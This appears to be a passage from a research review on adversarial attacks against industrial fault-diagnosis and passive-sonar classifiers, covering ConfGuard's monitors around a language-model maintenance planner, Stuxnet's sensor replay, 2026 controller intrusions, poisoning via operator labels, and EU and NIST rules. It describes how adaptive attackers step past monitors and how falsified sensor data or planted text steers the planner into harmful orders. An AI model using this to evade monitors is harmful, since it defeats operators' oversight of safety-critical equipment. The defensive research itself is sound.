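The second monitor uses a fixed rule to derive an urgency class (maintain now, inspect or no action) from the interval, and rejects the planner's order if the order's class differs. The planner gets one more try before the case goes to a person. The printed rule assigns "maintain now" only when the whole interval lies below 25 cycles, which would require a predicted life below −3 cycles. The reported attacks could not have succeeded under that rule. The researchers' calculation of how fast an attacker can proceed instead assumes that the rule uses the lower end of the interval, which puts the trigger at a predicted life of about 53 cycles.

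#### The false-alarm rate

The operator chooses ρ, the average share of a clean engine's windows that the first monitor may send to a person. To set the threshold, the program runs the monitor over the complete histories of m clean engines and adds an imaginary engine on which every window is a false alarm. It then picks the strictest threshold that keeps the average share of flagged windows across all m + 1 engines at or below ρ. With ρ = 0.05, this requires at least 19 clean engines, because with fewer the imaginary engine alone pushes the average above the limit.

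Calibrating on whole histories matters because a rejected window stays out of the record, which may make the next windows look wrong too. When the check was calibrated window by window, with a record of only five predictions, it flagged 14 per cent of clean windows against a target of 5 per cent. The final version flagged 2.7 per cent of the 10,196 test windows. The guarantee holds only on average over engines like those used for calibration, and one engine in ten had more than 7.6 per cent of its windows flagged.

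#### Attackers who know the monitor

The table gives the share of healthy-engine windows on which a sensor attack could trigger needless maintenance. In the last column, the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it.

| Defence | Clean windows sent to a person | Fixed perturbation | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | not tested |
| Adversarial training | none | 3.7% | 48.5% |
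| Limit on the interval's width | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Detector of unusual sensor data | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| ConfGuard's first monitor | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector of unusual data worked perfectly until the attacker took its threshold into account. ConfGuard's advantage in the last column holds only for a single step. An attacker can keep every step within the limit, and each accepted prediction enters the record used to judge the next. To cause a false alarm, the attacker must lower the prediction by 72 cycles from the cap of 125. Each step can lower it by about 21, so the limit delays the alarm by only four cycles. An idealised attacker of this kind caused a false alarm on 63.8 per cent of healthy windows. Updating the record only at a human inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0 per cent.

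The attacks could hardly make a failing engine look healthy. The researchers' gradient attack typically raised a prediction by at most 8.8 cycles but could lower it by 67, so the low rate of hidden failures reflects the network's resistance to upward shifts more than the monitor's effectiveness.

With the language model in the loop, the sensor attack led to a harmful order in 54 per cent of cases when the only defence was a careful prompt, and in 12 per cent with both monitors. The second monitor alone raised this to 88 per cent, because the planner had often hedged by ordering an inspection and the monitor required the maintenance that the falsified interval called for. Against planted text, the second monitor by design let no wrong urgency class through, but it does not check other fields such as part numbers.

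Attackers can also target human review. A perturbation designed to trigger the first monitor sent 96.1 per cent of cases to a person. Arunkumar and colleagues note that such an attack is at least conspicuous, but they offer no defence against it.

The method does not transfer directly to a fault diagnosis model, because every class probability lies between 0 and 1 and no value in that range is physically impossible. The underlying rule might still transfer. A spalled bearing does not heal, so a diagnosis that changes from "faulty" to "normal" without a recorded repair deserves an inspection. Nobody appears to have tested that rule against an attacker.

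### What carries over to passive sonar

Most of these checks need either control of the source or a model of it, and a passive listener has neither. One standard defence against falsified readings is to add a secret variation to the plant's controls and look for it in the sensor readings. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues reject this for street counters because nobody can actuate a counter, and a hydrophone has the same limitation. Checks based on a residual also need an expected signal to compare with the recording. According to *UA-Bench*, calculating how a sound arrives requires knowing the depth and range of its source, which a passive listener would first have to estimate. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* adds that bubbles in ship wakes create false targets and that sharp temperature layers bend the sound's path, so even an honest recording could differ greatly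 from the prediction.

A listener can still check the parts of an answer against one another and against the recording. *From Signals to Evidence* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reports a vessel's shaft rate, blade rate and machinery tones along with its identity. An analyst could compare those figures with a DEMON spectrum of the recording, much as a maintenance engineer checks a knock rate. The published tests used simulated recordings of four vessels and did not include an attack. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a convincing explanation may not reflect the evidence behind a prediction.

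AIS, the radio system on which ships broadcast their identity and position, provides another comparison. *ShipEcho* (2026) predicts underwater noise from these broadcasts, and near Haifa its predictions matched a hydrophone's daily levels to within a few decibels. That is too coarse to reveal perturbations as faint as those of Feng and colleagues. The broadcasts could still contradict a false label, for example if the classifier reports a tug where only a tanker is transmitting. They cannot be used to check vessels that do not broadcast, including many small craft and any ship that has switched off its transmitter to avoid notice.

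## What deployed systems, incident records and rules show

Web searches up to early December 2026 found no report of an adversarial-example attack on a deployed fault diagnosis model or sonar classifier, though they did find reports of hackers falsifying industrial readings and of navies using machine learning to listen for submarines. Such searches can miss database entries that describe an attack in different terms.

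The closest entries in incident collections describe a research demonstration and a planned deployment rather than attacks in the field. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 159*, security researchers at the Chinese company Tencent used crafted inputs to mislead the lane recognition in Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla questioned whether the method was practical on real roads. An entry in the OECD's similar monitor, *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance* (2025), covers a planned British system and notes that no incident has occurred. *Position* (2024), a proposal for reporting AI security incidents, observed that such incidents did not yet seem widespread and argued that this was the time to start collecting them.

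The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A navy is unlikely to announce that an enemy hid a submarine from its classifier, and plant operators have little reason to publicise a break-in. Victims may also not notice an attack. If a bearing fails a week after a model diagnosed it as normal, the obvious explanation is an ordinary model error, and the stored signal still looks like vibration. Only an independent recording from the same moment would reveal that the signal had been altered. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* points out that engineers may have to recover a whole underwater platform to find out why a model failed, and in deep water they cannot always do so.

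### Stuxnet and the 21-second recording

Stuxnet, a malicious program that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s, is the best-documented case of falsified industrial sensor readings, and it involved no machine learning. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) uses the program's code and footage of the plant to reconstruct how it worked. Stuxnet contained two attacks, and the earlier one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges until their rotors were under dangerous stress.

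Natanz already used a simple form of vibration monitoring. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the protection system seems to have relied mainly on an accelerometer on each centrifuge. If the vibration passed a set level, valves closed and cut that centrifuge off from the others. The plant also had many pressure sensors.

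The pressure attack proceeded in four steps:

1. The malicious code placed itself between the controller's normal program and its inputs and outputs. It passed every signal on unchanged until the process reached a particular state.
2. It recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds and replayed them in a loop. The control room displays and the software alarms received the loop instead of the live readings.
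3. It closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a group while gas kept flowing in, so the pressure rose in the rest.
4. It stopped after a fixed time, or earlier if certain conditions were met, such as a pressure near the gas inlet of five times the normal value.

The plant's own program kept running throughout the attack, but it received false inputs and its commands no longer reached the valves. The security company Symantec also found that the code replayed normal operating values to keep the operators from noticing.

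Replay did not stop separate pressure controllers from opening the exhaust valves whenever the pressure rose too high. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the attackers overwrote the sensors' calibration so that these controllers treated any reading as normal. He also thinks the attackers probably watched the true vibration readings to decide when to stop.

Langner shows that Stuxnet's later attack, which changed the speed of the rotors, suspended the controller's normal program and did not replay recorded values, although many accounts say it did. The attack raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again. Any display that took its figures from the controller's memory would have shown the last stored speed, which would have looked normal because the speed hardly ever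 changes in normal operation. Staff could have heard the difference if they had taken off their ear protectors.

It is unclear how much damage the pressure attack did. Up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed in the plant's early period, close to the 18 per cent that the Institute estimated for some versions of the attack. But the Institute says incompetent operation could also explain the crash rate.

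### Falsified displays in 2026

Attackers have since falsified readings with much less effort. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, describes intrusions into these controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other equipment. The intruders reached them over the internet with the manufacturers' own programming software. They altered the data on operators' displays and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site they kept the controller's working program and added instructions that overrode its safety limits. A few of the intrusions disrupted operations and cost the victims money.

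Lyngaas, a CNN reporter, described breaches of fuel tank gauges at petrol stations in several US states. Officials suspected that Iranian hackers were behind these too. The gauges were connected to the internet without passwords. In some cases the hackers changed the displayed fuel level but not the amount of fuel in the tanks, and nobody is known to have been harmed.

### Replay or perturb

These cases show that attackers can get between an instrument and whoever relies on it, but not that they need gradients. An intruder who can write to the sensor data needs only a recording from the same sensor, made when the machine was healthy, to replace the signal. A perturbation also requires a copy or surrogate of the model and some knowledge of how the system divides the signal into windows and scales them.

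Replaying a genuine recording of a healthy machine is also a more dependable way to hide a fault than adversarial perturbation, because any competent classifier should label the recording normal. Targeted PGD usually failed against five of Chen and Yan's six bearing networks, even with full access to the model.

A replayed recording's weakness is that it does not reflect the machine's current state. Real vibration contains random noise, so two 21-second stretches never match sample for sample, and a program that compared new data with old would detect a looped recording on its second pass. A longer recording avoids the repetition but may not match the machine's current speed. If an intruder replays a CWRU recording made at 1,797 revolutions per minute while the shaft turns at 1,730, the shaft rates differ by 1.1 hertz. A window of 0.17 seconds can only separate frequencies at least about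 6 hertz apart, so the classifier would probably miss the mismatch. A spectrum of ten seconds of signal would reveal it to anyone with an independent speed reading.

The intruder could stretch the recording by about 4 per cent to correct the shaft rate. That would also lower a 3,000 hertz resonance by about 110 hertz, but the resonances of a steel housing do not change with shaft speed. A perturbation avoids both problems because it is added to the live signal. Gradient-based attacks on stored data therefore make most sense against a plant that already checks for replay, and few published attacks on fault diagnosis assume such a plant.

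Military analysts have reached a similar view of adversarial attacks in general. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues considered an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from cameras, radar and the interception of radio signals. They concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because the attacks require a lot of knowledge, are hard to deliver, and often work less well than cheaper methods. They added that an enemy already inside the computer network could do something more destructive than alter pixels.

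The study's own experiment suggests that delivering an attack is a bigger obstacle than not knowing the details of the network. It used FGSM against a simple network that classified 73 per cent of small photographs correctly. The attack reduced accuracy to 8 per cent with full knowledge of the network, and to 18 per cent with neither the training data nor the right network design. The experiment covered only one small network and one collection of photographs, and the study did not cover sonar or attempts to create false targets.

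An attacker in the water can also use cruder methods. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* lists synthetic whale calls that mask a submarine, false targets that overwhelm the listener, and replayed recordings. None of these requires a gradient or the exact timing that a transmitted perturbation needs.

### Where classifiers are in use

The same review gives the clearest case of a fielded passive sonar classifier, reporting that Ocean of Things, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, has deployed thousands of floats that classify vessel signatures on board.

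Other navies and programmes are at an earlier stage or disclose less. In July 2026, US Navy helicopters dropped sonobuoys (floating hydrophones) during an exercise near Hawaii, and a Lockheed Martin system called SensorMAX helped the crews identify targets. Peck's *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (2026) reports this as a test, and most of its details come from the manufacturer. The British plan in the OECD's monitor would use hundreds of underwater drones to track Russian submarines by sound. For side-scan sonar, *The Navy's AI Playbook* (2026), from the trade site ExecutiveBiz, reports a US Navy contract of nearly 100 million dollars to speed up software that teaches unmanned vehicles to find mines. None of these accounts describes the models in enough detail to compare them with the networks that researchers have attacked.

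Unlike those networks, SensorMAX lets operators label a new sound, retrain the model and send a small update to the helicopters. Lockheed Martin says the retraining takes under five minutes. The RAND team says that once a defender detects an adversarial attack, protecting the model against that specific example is often trivial. Fast retraining would help with this and would also make an attacker's copy of the weights out of date, although perturbations often transfer between similar networks.

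Updating the classifier with operators' labels could also allow poisoning. An enemy who played a misleading sound near the sonobuoys might get an operator to label it wrongly, and the update would then spread the error to other aircraft. No public account mentions a test of this.

Evidence about industrial condition monitoring is thinner. According to ExecutiveBiz, the US Navy uses AI to predict when ship parts will fail, so that a maintenance team needs to stock one replacement instead of fifteen. There appears to be no official count of the factories that use neural networks to diagnose vibration, or of how many let the diagnosis stop a machine. The second figure matters more for safety, because where a classifier only schedules repairs and a fixed vibration limit still trips the machine, as at Natanz, fooling the classifier delays a repair but does not disable the alarm.

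### Two surveys of underwater research

In their December 2024 review, Aubard and colleagues found four papers on adversarial attacks against sonar models and none on formally verifying the models' robustness. They explain that existing verification tools mostly handle classification and struggle with detection and mapping, which underwater vehicles also need.

Only two of the four study inputs computed to deceive a classifier: Feng and colleagues' attack on ship classifiers and the Lambertian attack on side-scan images. The other two are ROSAR, the team's own study, which was concerned with dropouts in bad weather, and the "noise adversarial" training method, which imitates speckle.

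The review also shows that ordinary changes in conditions can sharply reduce a model's performance. A model that detected pipelines in side-scan images had an average precision of 98 per cent on its training data and 15 per cent on images from another date and altitude. An operator of such a model would have trouble telling whether poor detections came from an attack or from a change of altitude.

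*Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*, published in March 2026, gives reasons why defences developed on land often fail under water. Besides the shortage of realistic attack examples for adversarial training, it names two:

- **Certified defences** cover only perturbations within a set limit, an assumption that the review considers invalid for sound that has travelled through the sea. Nothing forces an enemy's loudspeaker, or the sea, to respect the limit.
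- **Detectors of unusual data** look for departures from normal statistics. Underwater sound changes so much with season, weather and traffic that such departures are common without any attack.

The review is less reliable on how hard it is to update a model under water. It estimates that sending a 10-megabyte network over an acoustic link of 10 to 100 kilobits per second would take 13 to 130 hours. Ten megabytes is 80 million bits, which takes 13 to 133 minutes at those speeds, so "hours" seems to be a mistake for "minutes". Transmission errors would lengthen this, but a defender could replace a compromised model on a submerged sensor within a day. Battery capacity still limits updates, since receiving for two hours at about 5 watts uses about 10 watt-hours, and the review gives the capacity of compact sensors as 10 to 100 watt-hours.

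### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs, and it lists adversarial examples among the threats. Providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to them. The article sets no perturbation budget, test method or minimum robust accuracy, so a provider that tested only against FGSM could argue that it had taken some measures.

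The duty would not apply to many of the models covered here. The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which could cover a model that shuts down a pump but probably not one that only helps to plan maintenance. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which rules out most naval sonar. A port authority's ship classifier is not excluded, but it does not obviously belong to any high-risk category either.

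The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as energy supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. For models that predict or classify, it distinguishes evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy, and sorts attackers by their aims, abilities and knowledge. Every adversarial example in this field counts as evasion. The document is voluntary guidance that gives engineers a shared vocabulary but doesn't set a standard that systems must pass.

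Defence research has moved towards testing whole systems. DARPA's SABER programme, announced in 2025, is meant to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield equipment as an enemy would, combining adversarial inputs with electronic warfare and conventional hacking. It focuses on autonomous ground and air vehicles.
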